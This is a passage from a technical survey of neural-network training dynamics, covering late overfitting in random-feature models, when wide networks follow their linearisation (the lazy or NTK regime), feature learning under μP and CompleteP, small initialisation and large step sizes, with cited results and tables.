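Close to the threshold, a tenfold increase in the final error comes with a delay roughly a hundred times as long.

In both analyses of the linear model, the test error rises only because of noise. *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* proves that without noise, the test error in this kind of regression can only fall. Yet Ma and colleagues used exact targets, and their models overfitted badly.

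A random-feature model usually cannot represent the target exactly, even with the best possible weights. Advani and colleagues argue that the part it cannot represent acts as noise, which the model fits on the training examples just as it would fit random errors in the labels. To test this, they generated 50 noise-free examples from a network with 20 hidden neurons and trained random-feature models of different widths on them. They then replaced the targets with a rule that the features could represent, plus random noise of the same size as the missing part. The final test errors were nearly the same in both cases. A residual like the 0.01 in the worked example can therefore arise even when the labels are perfectly accurate.

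Their larger simulations show the same dependence on width that Ma and colleagues found. They trained the output weights of models with 1 to 16,326 random ReLU features on 300 noisy examples. Overfitting was worst near 300 features. With the best stopping time, the largest model made the best predictions, but after very long training the best model had only about 60 features. The labels were so noisy that fitting them completely raised the large models' test error more than their flexibility lowered it.

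They also trained models on 1,024 MNIST pictures of sevens and nines, where the peak near the threshold was less pronounced. They attributed this partly to shorter training, since computing limits restricted these runs to 5,000 passes over the data, compared with 75,000 to 150,000 in the other experiments. If so, the MNIST runs ended before most of the rise in test error had appeared.

### Exact curves for large models

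Bodin and Macris (2021), in *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, derived the whole test-error curve of the random-feature model itself. They let m, n and d grow together in fixed proportions, with a linear target and noisy labels. Their formulas are integrals over eigenvalue distributions and can be evaluated numerically for any t. The derivation assumes, without a full proof, that certain random quantities stay close to their averages in large models. Simulations agreed closely with the formulas.

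At t = 10¹⁰, the curves have the usual peak at m = n. (One unit of time here equals n units in Ma and colleagues' work.) Stopping between t = 1 and t = 10 gives a lower test error than the final solution, and near m = n the error dips shortly before the peak starts to form. So the delay also occurs outside small experiments with 500 examples.

A simple three-stage picture also leaves out some of the curves' behavior. When the model has far more features than examples, the test error can stay flat until long after the training error has settled, then fall again. With twice as many features as examples, noisy labels and large starting weights, the test error can rise and later fall in a long bump, so a late rise in a random-feature model need not be permanent. If the activation function is close to linear, a second peak can also appear at n = d, and it seems to develop earlier than the one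 at m = n.

The eigenvalues of image and text data often decline steadily as a power law, with no clear gap between useful and harmful directions. In *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026) solved a linear model with such a spectrum, with random noise in the training steps but none in the targets. The time needed to learn each direction again varied inversely with its eigenvalue. The test error fell to a minimum and then rose, while the random variation in the weights increased. A gap in the spectrum prolongs the period of low test error, but a late rise can happen without one.

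### A signal that appears and then disappears

One can also look for overfitting in the weights. Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, trained a linear model with many outputs, whose weights form a square matrix. They used noisy targets and a true rule consisting of a single direction with strength θ. During training, they tracked the eigenvalues of the sum of the weight matrix and its transpose. Noise produces a continuous band of eigenvalues. If the rule is strong enough compared with the noise, one eigenvalue separates from the band, and its eigenvector points partly along the true direction.

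In the main example, half of the input directions have a learning rate of 1 and the other half 0.01. The rule appears early in the fast half, and an eigenvalue leaves the band. The slow half then fits more and more noise, and its noisy weights grow up to ten times as large as those in the fast half. This widens the band until it covers the separate eigenvalue. By then the model has learned the rule more completely than before, but the rule no longer stands out from the noise.

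The outcome depends on the rule's strength, θ. A weak rule never becomes visible, a strong one becomes visible and stays visible, and one of intermediate strength is visible only for a limited time. In the intermediate case, the eigenvector matched the true direction best at some point during that time. This division into three cases is a conjecture supported by calculations. The intermediate case disappears if all directions have the same learning rate, so noise alone does not cause it. Temporary visibility also occurred in simulations with a power-law spectrum. With less data, a rule must be stronger to become visible at all. The minimum θ is 1.69 with as many examples as input dimensions, and about 41 with a hundredth as many.

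This adds to the account by Ma and colleagues by distinguishing a signal that is no longer visible from one that has been lost. But it does not directly concern test error, and Coeurdoux and colleagues leave the exact relation to future work. In a two-layer network with a smooth activation function, they saw isolated eigenvalues appear and vanish in both layers at the same times. In a small attention model, only one of the three weight matrices showed the effect. Another had isolated eigenvalues unrelated to the true rule, so an isolated eigenvalue does not prove that a network has learned something useful.

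### When the test error never rises

Slow directions do not always cause overfitting. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) studied kernel models trained on labels that follow a linear rule, except for a fixed fraction set by coin flips. When the input dimension and the number of examples are both large, the kernel matrix is effectively the sum of two parts. The first is linear in the inputs and lets the model learn the rule. The second is a multiple of the identity matrix and lets the model fit each example separately, with little effect on its other predictions.

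Whether the test error rises late in training depends on the relative strength of the two parts, where strength is the square root of a part's coefficient. If 10% of the labels are random, the error eventually rises when the linear part is more than about 1.03 times as strong as the other part. Below this threshold, the error keeps falling until the model fits all the training labels, including the random ones. The threshold depends on the fraction of random labels but not on the number of examples per input dimension.

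The proof supports the mechanism in the cases where the test error rises. In those cases, the directions with the smallest eigenvalues add the most harmful variation per unit of useful signal, and they are also the last to converge. On the other side of the threshold, these directions are still the slowest, but they are no longer the most harmful, and training them to convergence improves the predictions. The error therefore rises slowly only if the slowest directions are also the most harmful.

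The damage is also much smaller than at m = n. The identity part adds the same positive amount to every eigenvalue, so none can come close to zero. In the example mapped in detail, training to the end raised test error by at most a few tenths of a percentage point. This agrees with the experiments of Ma and colleagues at m = n², where the Gram matrix is close to the kernel's and overfitting was too small to notice.

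Models with fixed features can still get worse at classifying real images. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained only the output weights of convolutional networks with random, frozen filters, for up to 10¹² steps. The 7,000 training images showed cats and dogs with correct labels and cars with random ones. As the models fitted the random car labels, their predictions on new images of cats and dogs eventually got worse.

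### Four signs of the mechanism

Before applying this account to neural networks or image generators, one can check for four signs that are more specific than a slow, late rise in test error.

**The eigenvalues predict the timing.** The rise in test error should end at a time of about 1/r for the smallest eigenvalues that affect it, and become visible earlier, at a time that scales as 1/√r. If these eigenvalues were a hundred times smaller and the residual stayed the same, the rise should end a hundred times later and become visible about ten times later. In a network whose kernel changes, testing this requires measuring the eigenvalues again during training, not only at initialisation.

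Among models trained on the same data, those with the largest final test errors should take the longest to reach them. If the worst models deteriorate first, something other than small eigenvalues is probably responsible.

After the minimum at time t₀, root-mean-square test error should rise by less than a constant times √(t − t₀). For a fixed kernel and squared loss, we can calculate the constant from the sizes of the target and the features. Faster growth would rule out the fixed-kernel explanation, but slower growth is only weak evidence for it, because many other processes are also slow, including the logarithmic growth of weights under cross-entropy.

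**The harm comes from the small-eigenvalue directions.** To test this, one can take a model from late in training, remove the part of its weights along these directions, and measure the training and test errors again. If small eigenvalues caused the overfitting, the test error should fall back close to its earlier minimum while the training error hardly changes. This is the most direct of the four tests because it identifies the part of the model that causes the overfitting instead of inferring it from the shape of a curve.

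## When do wide networks follow a linear model, and for how long?

A two-layer network has the same formula as the random-feature model, but training changes its hidden vectors bⱼ as well as its output weights aⱼ. If the hidden vectors barely move, the network behaves like the random-feature model, including its slow deterioration. In extremely wide networks, this provably holds throughout training. At ordinary widths, the network follows the random-feature model for a while and then diverges from it.

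### Why width freezes the hidden weights

E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Optimization and Generalization Properties of Two-layer Neural Network*, study the network f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, bⱼ·x), with inputs of length 1 and targets no larger than 1. The hidden vectors start as random unit vectors and the output weights start at or near zero. Gradient flow on the squared loss then trains both layers. If ρ is the root-mean-square training error, the speeds satisfy

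|daⱼ/dt| ≤ ‖bⱼ‖ρ and ‖dbⱼ/dt‖ ≤ |aⱼ|ρ.

The gradient for a hidden vector is proportional to the neuron's output weight, so the hidden vector moves slowly while that weight is small, even if the training error is large.

In a wide network, the output weights stay small because all m neurons contribute to the prediction, so a tiny change in each is enough to remove the error. The loss shrinks at least as fast as exp(−mλt), where λ is 1/n times the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix that infinitely many random features would give. (One unit of time here equals m units in the previous section, where the slow-deterioration paper divided the speed by m.) By the time the error is gone, each output weight has changed by at most about 2/(mλ), and each hidden vector by at most about 4/(mλ)². With λ = 0.001 and m = 100,000, these limits are 0.02 and 0.0004. The hidden vectors have length 1, so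 they have hardly turned, while the small output weights together produce an output of normal size.

This argument has to avoid circularity. The error shrinks quickly only while the kernel stays near its starting value, which requires the weights to barely move, which in turn depends on the error shrinking quickly. E and colleagues avoid the problem by considering the first moment at which the kernel has changed by a quarter of its smallest eigenvalue. Up to that moment, the error shrinks quickly and the limits on weight movement hold. In a wide enough network, those limits imply that the kernel has changed by less than this amount, so it never reaches the threshold.

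### A guarantee for the whole of training

Their theorem requires the width m to be at least of order n²λ⁻⁴, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the allowed probability of failure. If the output weights start no larger than about 1/√m, the outputs of the network and its random-feature model differ by at most order 1/(λ√m) for every input of length 1 throughout training.

The required width grows at least as fast as n⁶, because λ cannot exceed 1/n. For 200 examples, that is about 6 × 10¹³ neurons, ignoring constant factors. Making λ ten times smaller raises the required width by a factor of 10,000, which is awkward for a theory in which small eigenvalues explain overfitting.

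However, the condition is probably much stronger than necessary. At the smallest width the theorem allows, the guaranteed difference is at most of order 1/n², or 0.000025 for 200 examples, and the two models don't need to agree that closely. The required width comes from the proof technique, and real networks follow their random-feature models at far smaller widths. E and colleagues trained both models on 50 examples in ten dimensions, with a single neuron as the target function. At m = 1,000, the two models had almost the same training and test curves. At m = 50, both fitted the data, but the network did so faster and predicted slightly better. At m = 4, only the network could fit the data, and it predicted better than it had at m = 50.

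So following the linear model can be a disadvantage. E and colleagues prove this for a large class of functions, those that are weighted averages of neurons. For any training set of n examples in d dimensions, the random-feature model has an error of at least order 1/(d(n + 1)^(1/d)) on some function in the class, no matter when training stops. In 100 dimensions, going from a thousand examples to a million lowers this bound by only 7%. The same bound applies to a network wide enough for the theorem, up to the small difference between the two models. With a suitable penalty on its weights, a two-layer network can instead learn every function in the class with an error that falls roughly as 1/√n.

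### Which parameters the linear model includes

Lee and colleagues proved a similar result for fully connected networks of any depth, with hidden layers of equal width m. They assume a smooth activation function, an infinite-width tangent kernel whose smallest eigenvalue is positive, and a step size below the stability limit. The network's output then stays within order 1/√m of its linearisation throughout training. The constant in this bound can depend on the depth and the training set, so the theorem does not give the width needed for a particular data set. The smoothness assumption excludes ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, though many of the experiments used it.

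The two theorems compare the network with different linear models. E and colleagues compare it with a random-feature model, in which only the output weights change. Lee and colleagues linearise the network in all its parameters. For two layers, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, write out the full linearisation. Without the overall scale factor, it is

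f_lin(x) = f(x; θ₀) + Σⱼ Δaⱼ φ(bⱼ·x) + Σⱼ aⱼ (Δbⱼ·x) φ′(bⱼ·x),

where φ is the activation function, aⱼ and bⱼ are the starting weights, and Δaⱼ and Δbⱼ are the changes during training. The first sum is a random-feature model with m adjustable weights. The second adds another md, one for each coordinate of each hidden vector.

Every term in the second sum contains a starting output weight, so the sum disappears and the two linear models coincide when these weights are zero. When they are large, small changes in many hidden vectors add up, so a network can be lazy and still differ from the random-feature model. The bound of E and colleagues therefore gets worse as the starting output weights grow. Lee and colleagues use weights of ordinary size and divide the output by √m, so both sums matter in their scaling.

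Lee and colleagues tested much larger networks than the two-layer theory covers. They trained a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons on 256 CIFAR-10 images of horses and planes. Its outputs, individual weights and test loss stayed close to the predictions of the linearised network. A residual network with 1,024 channels also tracked its linearisation closely when both were trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with squared loss, small batches and momentum. The difference between network and linearisation shrank with width but grew with the number of examples, so a network that is wide enough for a few hundred images may be too narrow for a large data set.

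They also found that the kernel measured at the start of training gives better predictions than the infinite-width kernel. In their tests, the amount a network's kernel changed during training shrank roughly as 1/m, where m is the width. But the kernel already differed from the infinite-width kernel by order 1/√m before training, because the starting weights are random. In a wide network, the random starting weights therefore cause more of the deviation from the infinite-width kernel than training does.

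### Early agreement at ordinary widths

The smallest eigenvalue appears in all these guarantees because the network has to fit its slowest direction before it leaves the region where the linearisation is accurate. Misiakiewicz and Montanari express this as an inequality. Let s be the smallest singular value of the gradient matrix J₀, D the distance the linearised model's weights must travel to fit the data, and L the largest rate at which J changes per unit of distance. If

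L × D ≤ s/4,

the network has a perfect fit close to the one the linearised model would find. A small s makes the inequality harder to satisfy in two ways, since it lowers the right-hand side and can also make D larger.

The smallest eigenvalue doesn't matter if the network only has to stay close to its linear model up to a fixed time. For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues bound the gap between the two after K steps, relative to the initial error, by roughly κK², where κ measures how far a model is from being lazy and the steps are about as large as stability allows. The bound is useful for about 1/√κ steps. In a two-layer network with the √m scaling, κ falls as 1/√m, so the guaranteed number of steps grows only as the fourth root of the width, and a network 10,000 times wider gets ten times as many. For agreement at all times, their theorem needs an output scale that grows as 1/s³. They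 consider the short-term bound informative for large problems with very unequal eigenvalues, where training usually stops long before the slowest directions converge.

E and colleagues also bound the test error early in training. When the output weights start at order 1/m, each grows at most in proportion to t, so the hidden vectors move by an amount of order t², plus a small term of order t/m. The bound assumes that m is larger than n and that an infinitely wide random-feature model can represent the target with bounded coefficients. If training stops at t = √n/m, the squared test error is then at most of order 1/m + 1/√n. With slightly more than 10,000 neurons and 10,000 examples, training stops at about t = 0.01, when the hidden vectors have moved by order 0.0001. The same stopping time gives a rate of 1/√n for widths down to about n^(7/8).

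The theory therefore supports the claim that extremely wide networks follow the linear model throughout training, and that networks of many widths, including some with fewer neurons than examples, follow it early on. Only the claim about extremely wide networks covers the late stage of training, when the directions with the smallest eigenvalues converge.

### When the early model is linear in the inputs too

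In *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove that a two-layer network's early predictions match those of a model that is linear in its inputs as well as its weights. When the output weights also train, the model has an extra term that depends on the input's norm.

The result holds with high probability under these conditions:

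- The inputs have mean zero and come from independent random coordinates through a linear transformation. Their coordinates have an average variance of 1, and no direction has a very large variance.
- The number of examples n is at least of order d^(1+α), for some constant α between 0 and 1/4.
- The width m is at least of order d^(1+α) when only the hidden weights train. Training the output weights requires order d^(2+α), unless the activation function averages to zero over a standard normal input.
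- The untrained network outputs zero, and the learning rate is small enough.

The agreement lasts until t = c·d·log d, for some constant c. Up to then, the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions on the training data is at most a negative power of d, and they also agree on typical new inputs. The targets only have to be bounded.

The eigenvalues of the initial tangent kernel explain the time limit. In the simplest case, where only the hidden weights train, the directions in which the outputs vary linearly with the inputs are learned at rates of order 1/d. Hu and colleagues prove that the rest of the kernel contributes rates of at most order 1/d^(1+α). By t = c·d·log d, the linear directions have had time to converge, provided the inputs vary substantially in every direction, while the others have barely started. The agreement can therefore last until the linear model has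 nearly converged.

The width condition does not depend on n, the number of examples, so the theorem covers networks with far fewer neurons than examples. In one test, a network with 256 hidden neurons was trained on 20,000 examples in 50 dimensions. For about 1,000 steps, its training and test losses were indistinguishable from those of the linear model. The linear model then stopped improving, while the network kept improving. Two networks with four hidden layers, one of them convolutional, showed the same pattern when trained to tell cats from horses in CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. After about 1,000 steps, both networks began to learn the part of the labels that no linear function of the pixels can capture.

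### Where the paths part

Ma, Wu and E (2020), in *The Quenching-Activation Behavior of the Gradient Descent Dynamics for Two-layer Neural Network*, followed individual neurons to see what happens after the early phase. They began with unlimited data, computing the error as an exact average over all inputs, so the network could not overfit. It had m = 200 neurons and d = 100 input dimensions, its output weights started at zero, and the target was a single neuron.

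At first, the output weights changed much faster than the hidden vectors, and the network's error followed that of the random-feature model. The two errors began to differ at about the time the random-feature model's error levelled off. In the second phase, the output weights of most neurons shrank towards zero, which left their hidden vectors almost stationary. Ma and colleagues call these neurons quenched. At the end of training, only two of the 200 neurons contributed significantly to the output.

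The first phase creates the conditions for the second. Random neurons are a poor basis for a target that depends on one direction in a 100-dimensional space, so the best random-feature solution gives a few of them large output weights. As the network approaches this solution, the hidden vectors of those neurons receive large gradients and start to turn. The neurons that became active were roughly the ones with large weights in the random-feature solution.

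Other targets changed the second phase but not the first. With a target spread evenly over a circle of neurons, the error fell in steps, with long plateaus that ended when another neuron became active. With a target made of 40 neurons, networks of 50 and 100 neurons ended with about 40 active. When the target was spread over a very large set of neurons, the network still left the random-feature path, but its neurons changed smoothly without splitting into active and quenched groups. The early agreement with the random-feature model therefore seems more general than the later takeover by a few neurons, which depends on the target being simple.

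### Between network-like and random-feature-like behaviour

With a limited training set, the outcome also depends on the width. These are four of the runs by Ma and colleagues:

| Width m | Examples n | Dimension d | Behaviour after the early phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 200 | 20 | Leaves the random-feature model; a few neurons dominate |
| 30 | 200 | 19 | Leaves it, and the test error then falls substantially |
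| 150 | 200 | 19 | Leaves it, but the test error soon levels off |
| 2,000 | 200 | 20 | Stays close to it throughout |

The last run shows that the theorem is conservative, since 2,000 neurons were enough where it would require more than 10¹³. Having more parameters than examples was not enough to make a network behave like the random-feature model. With 19 input dimensions, a two-layer network can fit 200 examples with about ten neurons, yet the network with 30 neurons still improved by leaving the random-feature path.

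Ma and colleagues call a run network-like if its test error keeps falling after the initial rapid descent, and random-feature-like if the test error stays flat or rises. They classify the run with 30 neurons as network-like and the run with 150 as random-feature-like, but admit that the criterion is subjective. The boundary is fuzzy, and they do not rule out a third kind of behaviour.

These labels describe the test error, not the kernel. The network with 150 neurons did leave the path of its random-feature model, but its test error improved little as a result. A flat or rising test error therefore does not prove that the hidden weights are frozen, and not every random-feature-like run is a case of lazy training. Fully trained networks can still closely resemble random-feature models, since their test error also peaked near m = n.

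### How the scaling changes the picture

All these experiments use an unscaled sum over neurons. When Ma and colleagues instead divided the sum by the width m, the hidden and output weights moved at similar speeds, and almost all of the 200 neurons changed substantially. The test error also changed more smoothly with width and hardly increased, even in very wide networks.

*Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit* (2020) distinguishes three regimes by how far the hidden weights move, relative to their starting size, as the width goes to infinity. If the relative movement tends to zero, training is approximately linear and resembles a random-feature model. If it grows without limit, the active neurons gather along a few directions. In the critical regime between these two, the relative movement stays finite. According to *Statistical Properties of Training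 & Generalization* (2026), the learning rate, together with the initial scale and the width, determines whether an infinitely wide network is lazy or learns features.

The starting scale can also determine how long a network takes to fit its data. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (2025) analyses large two-layer networks with m neurons that start in the lazy regime and train on pure noise. If the output scale starts above a threshold, the network fits the noise in time of order 1/m, and its output weights hardly change. If it starts below the threshold, the output weights first have to grow, which takes time of order m. Fitting then takes longer by a factor of order m², which is a million for a network with 1,000 neurons.

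### Cross-entropy and the end of the linear regime

The guarantees that hold for all time require the training error to reach zero at finite weights, after which the weights stop moving. Under cross-entropy with ordinary labels, the weights keep growing. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, prove that the tangent kernel of a ReLU network then eventually moves away from its infinite-width limit, however large the finite width. If the kernel stayed close to the limit, its smallest eigenvalue would stay positive and training would push the weights to infinity, which contradicts the assumption that the kernel stays close. A wide enough network can still follow the linear model up to any fixed time.

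Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, show that a wide network with a smooth activation function stays close to its linearisation for all time if the loss penalises distance from the starting weights, or if every class has a positive target probability, as in label smoothing. With two classes and a target probability of 0.9, the loss is lowest when the two outputs differ by log 9, or about 2.2, whereas a target of 1 would require an infinite difference. With either the penalty or the positive targets, the gap between the network and its linearisation shrinks roughly as 1/√m. A classifier trained without either must leave the linear regime at some point, but the theorem does not establish whether this happens before or after it starts to overfit.

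### When the kernel changes first

Small networks can enter the lazy phase later in training instead of starting in it. *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025) tracks the tangent kernel of networks that physicists use to infer how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum. In the standard network, which has hidden layers of 28 and 20 neurons, the kernel changes early in training. The lazy phase comes afterwards, when the network trains like a linear model with the kernel it has acquired. In a larger network, with two layers of 100 neurons, the lazy phase starts even later. The study interprets the early stage as a search for features that the network can learn, which takes longer when the network can represent more functions.

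## Is the early training of practical deep networks linear?

Early training usually isn't linear at ordinary widths and step sizes. The tangent kernel of a typical image classifier changes fastest during the first few passes over the data and much more slowly afterwards. The argument from early training assumes instead that a linear phase comes first and feature learning comes later, if at all.

### The kernel changes fastest at the start

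Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, followed the kernel of a 20-layer residual network through training on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. They measured the distance between the kernel matrices K and K′ at two moments as

1 − tr(KK′)/(‖K‖ ‖K′‖),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The distance is zero when one matrix is a multiple of the other. A kernel that merely doubles therefore counts as unchanged, even though the network then learns every direction twice as fast, so the measure can understate the departure from a linear model.

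The kernel changed rapidly for two or three epochs, then slowed to a low, steady speed that never reached zero. The same thing happened with a constant learning rate, so the usual learning rate cuts do not explain the slowdown. A wider residual network and a simple convolutional network behaved similarly.

Fort and colleagues also copied partly trained networks and continued training the copies on different random batches. Copies made in the first two or three epochs ended up in separate regions, with a barrier of higher error on the straight line between their weights. Copies made later had no such barrier. A linearised network with squared loss or cross-entropy could not have a barrier in the training loss, because that loss is convex in the weights.

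To find out when a linear model becomes adequate, they trained the full network for some number of epochs, linearised it at the weights it had reached, and then trained only the linear model. They stopped this second stage at its lowest test error. Linearising after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error from linearising at the start. Linearising after 30 to 90 epochs roughly matched the full network's result after 200 epochs.

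Large steps might have caused the early mismatch, so the full network was also continued at the lowest learning rate that would still converge in 1,000 epochs. It still beat the linear model if the switch came in the first few epochs, but not if it came later. So a linear model can describe slow training well from an early stage, but not from the start.

Later work has questioned how linear the second phase is. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, studied standard image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and confirmed the fast first phase, which lasted about 2,000 steps in their main example. After that, the kernel kept changing, but within a narrow range. Its distance from the kernel at step 2,000 grew at first and then levelled off, as did its distance from the kernels at steps 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000.

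This restricted movement still improved the network. In runs of 10,000 steps, final test accuracy was generally higher the later Zhou and colleagues switched to linearised training, even when they switched well after step 2,000. This result is consistent with the 30 to 90 epochs that Fort and colleagues needed, long after their fast phase had ended. Zhou and colleagues also found a counterexample in which the kernel kept changing throughout training, with no clear division into phases.

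In a vision transformer trained for 800 epochs, the kernel also changed early and then settled. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) reports that the kernel's difference from a reference kernel fell sharply in the first 50 epochs, and that the matrix looked the same at every checkpoint from epoch 219 onwards. But the matrix was computed on only ten training examples, so it has only ten eigenvalues and can't show whether the smallest eigenvalues of the full kernel, the ones that matter for slow deterioration, also stopped changing.

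Deep networks may therefore have an approximately linear phase, but the linearisation is around weights that training has already changed. The learning rates in that phase are eigenvalues of a learned kernel, so one cannot calculate them from the initialisation.

### What linearising at the start costs

Samarin and colleagues compared two well-known convolutional networks with their linearisations at initialisation. LeNet has about 60,000 parameters and AlexNet about 60 million. For AlexNet, they used photographs of ten kinds of snake from ImageNet, a large image collection. These are the test accuracies after training:

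| Network | Data | Full network | Linearised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 99.2% | 93.2% |
| LeNet, 60 times wider | MNIST | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 42.3% |
| LeNet, 60 times wider | CIFAR-10 | 78.8% | 65.6% |
| AlexNet | Snakes | 53.8% | 35.2% |
| AlexNet, 4 times wider | Snakes | 57.0% | 39.2% |

On MNIST, the linearised LeNet of standard width did about as well as logistic regression on the raw pixels. Widening the network closed most of the gap between the linearised and nonlinear versions, but a large gap remained on the harder data sets.

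Samarin and colleagues also tracked the outputs for individual MNIST images, because final accuracy is weak evidence about the first steps of training. At standard width, the outputs of LeNet and its linearisation diverged immediately and did not match even in the early epochs. They were still clearly different at three and five times the standard width, and became more alike in wider networks. This supports Diaz-Rodriguez's expectation that the match improves with width.

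Each of these results comes from a single run, and Samarin and colleagues could not rule out that much smaller steps would bring the two models closer. Fort and colleagues' runs at low learning rates suggest that smaller steps would not remove the whole gap, though those runs used a different kind of network.

The linearised models also fitted their training data poorly. For LeNet on CIFAR-10, this is partly because ten outputs for each of 50,000 images give 500,000 equations, far too many for 60,000 weights to satisfy exactly. But the linearised AlexNet had 60 million weights for 130,000 equations and still classified only 54.7% of its training images correctly. Samarin and colleagues suspect that fitting the rest would require moving along directions with very small singular values, where gradient descent makes little progress.

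That would match the slowness that random-feature theory predicts. But the full LeNet reached 92% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, while its linearisation reached 42.9%. Directions that are too slow to learn with the initial kernel don't necessarily stay slow in the real network.

### Feature learning at infinite width

Making a network wider brings it closer to its linearisation only under some parameterisations, which are rules for scaling the starting weights, outputs and step sizes with network size. For example, dividing a two-layer network's output by its width m instead of √m keeps it from becoming lazy. The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, does the same for deep networks by keeping the changes in the hidden layers comparable at every width, so even an infinitely wide network learns features. Developers use μP because a learning rate tuned on a narrow model also works for a wide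 one.

Depth can cause laziness in the same way. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, studied transformers in which each of L layers adds its result, multiplied by L^(−α), to a running total. If the total has to change by about 1 and all the layers push it in the same direction, each layer's result before scaling has to change by about L^(α−1). With α = 1/2, this change is about 0.1 for 100 layers and shrinks as the network gets deeper, so each layer approaches its linearisation. With α = 1, the change stays at about 1 at any depth. Dey and colleagues call this choice CompleteP because it keeps every layer non-lazy.

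In language models with 1.9 billion parameters, the largest tested, CompleteP reached the same loss as μP with 11.8% less computation when each method used its best ratio of width to depth, and with 34.4% less when the models were 179 layers deep. These savings are only indirect evidence that avoiding the linear regime helps, because CompleteP also keeps the learning rate well tuned as depth increases. But they do show that a method designed to avoid that regime can train large language models more efficiently than μP.

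The mathematics of this kind of training is much less developed. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) analyses transformers in the lazy regime and presents the result as a baseline for later theories to improve on. A full account of feature learning would need an equation for how the kernel evolves, and no such equation exists yet for transformers with several attention layers.

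### Small starting weights

A two-layer network with very small starting weights changes its features before its predictions. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, start all the weights at a size proportional to λ/√m, with λ small. While each neuron's set of active training examples stays the same, gradient flow gives

dbⱼ/dt = aⱼDⱼ and daⱼ/dt = bⱼ·Dⱼ.

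For squared loss and ReLU, Dⱼ is the remaining error times the input, summed over the examples that activate neuron j and divided by n. While the network's output is close to zero, the remaining error is about equal to the target, so Dⱼ depends only on which examples activate the neuron.

Suppose Dⱼ is constant with length 1, and a neuron starts with aⱼ = ‖bⱼ‖ = 0.001 and bⱼ perpendicular to Dⱼ. By t = 3, bⱼ has turned to within 6 degrees of Dⱼ. Both weights have grown about tenfold, but their product, which sets the neuron's contribution to the output, is still only 0.0001. The weights reach size 1 at about t = 7.6. Smaller initial weights would delay that point without slowing the turn.

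The theorem extends this to a whole network. For small enough λ, after a time proportional to log(1/λ), nearly all neurons either point along one of a few directions set by the data or are inactive on every training example. All the weights are still small then. The result requires data in general position and excludes neurons that start almost directly opposite their target direction. It also assumes that a function describing the alignment has no saddle points, which holds in several settings studied earlier but can fail for complex data. The required λ does not depend on the width, so the theorem also covers infinitely wide networks.

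During this phase, the network and its linearisation at initialisation both predict almost zero, so their outputs agree trivially. By the time the network begins to fit the data, its many random features have collapsed into a few directions, whereas the linearised model still has its original random features. This difference might not show up in a comparison of early loss curves.

Alignment can also stop the network from fitting the data. Boursier and Flammarion construct a simple data set on which a network with small starting weights never reaches zero training error, even with infinitely many neurons and unlimited training time. The neurons no longer point in enough different directions to represent the solution. Lazy networks avoid this problem because their features hardly move.

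*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens after alignment. Its approximation divides the neurons into dormant ones, with weights close to zero, and active ones. Each dormant neuron slowly grows as it turns towards the direction in which its output best matches the remaining error. The loss stays on a plateau until one neuron becomes large enough to affect the output. The active neurons then quickly adjust together and the loss drops, which changes the remaining error and starts the next round.

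The approximation predicted the order, timing and size of the drops in several kinds of network. In networks that learned modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, it predicted which wave-like patterns they would learn first. Kunin and colleagues prove that the approximation becomes exact for one simple type of network as the starting weights shrink to zero, but there is no general proof yet.

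### Linear in the inputs or linear in the parameters?

The simple network in that proof, called a diagonal linear network, separates two meanings of "linear". For two inputs, its output is

f(x) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂.

The output is always linear in the inputs x₁ and x₂, but it is not linear in the four weights. Suppose the inputs are independent with variance 1, the target is x₁ + 0.5x₂, and every weight starts at 0.001. Gradient flow on half the mean squared error then gives these times for each coefficient to reach half its final value:

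| Model | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression started at zero | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Diagonal linear network | 6.9 | 13.1 |
| The network's linearisation at the start | 350,000 | 350,000 |

All three models are linear in the inputs throughout training and end with the same function. The network learns the two coefficients one after the other, but its linearisation learns them together and takes about 27,000 times as long as the network takes to learn the second one.

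A model can also be linear in its parameters without being linear in its inputs, as the random-feature model shows. A deep network that first learns what a simple linear classifier would learn is not necessarily in the linear regime. The theorem by Hu and colleagues establishes both kinds of linearity, but only because its proof controls the tangent kernel at initialisation. For other networks, testing for the linear regime requires comparing training with the network's own linearisation or measuring the kernel directly.

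### Large steps

Step size alone can determine whether a network stays close to its initial kernel. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022) trained the same two-layer network several times from identical starting weights. The network had 1,500 hidden neurons, and the training data consisted of 2,000 noisy examples with 1,000-dimensional inputs. The target depended mainly on a single direction of the input.

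| Training method | Step size | Test error | Eigenvalues of the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on all the data | 5 | 0.364 | Almost unchanged |
| Small random batches | 0.1 | 0.369 | Almost unchanged |
| Small random batches | 22 | 0.238 | One separates from the rest |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | Many spread far from the rest |

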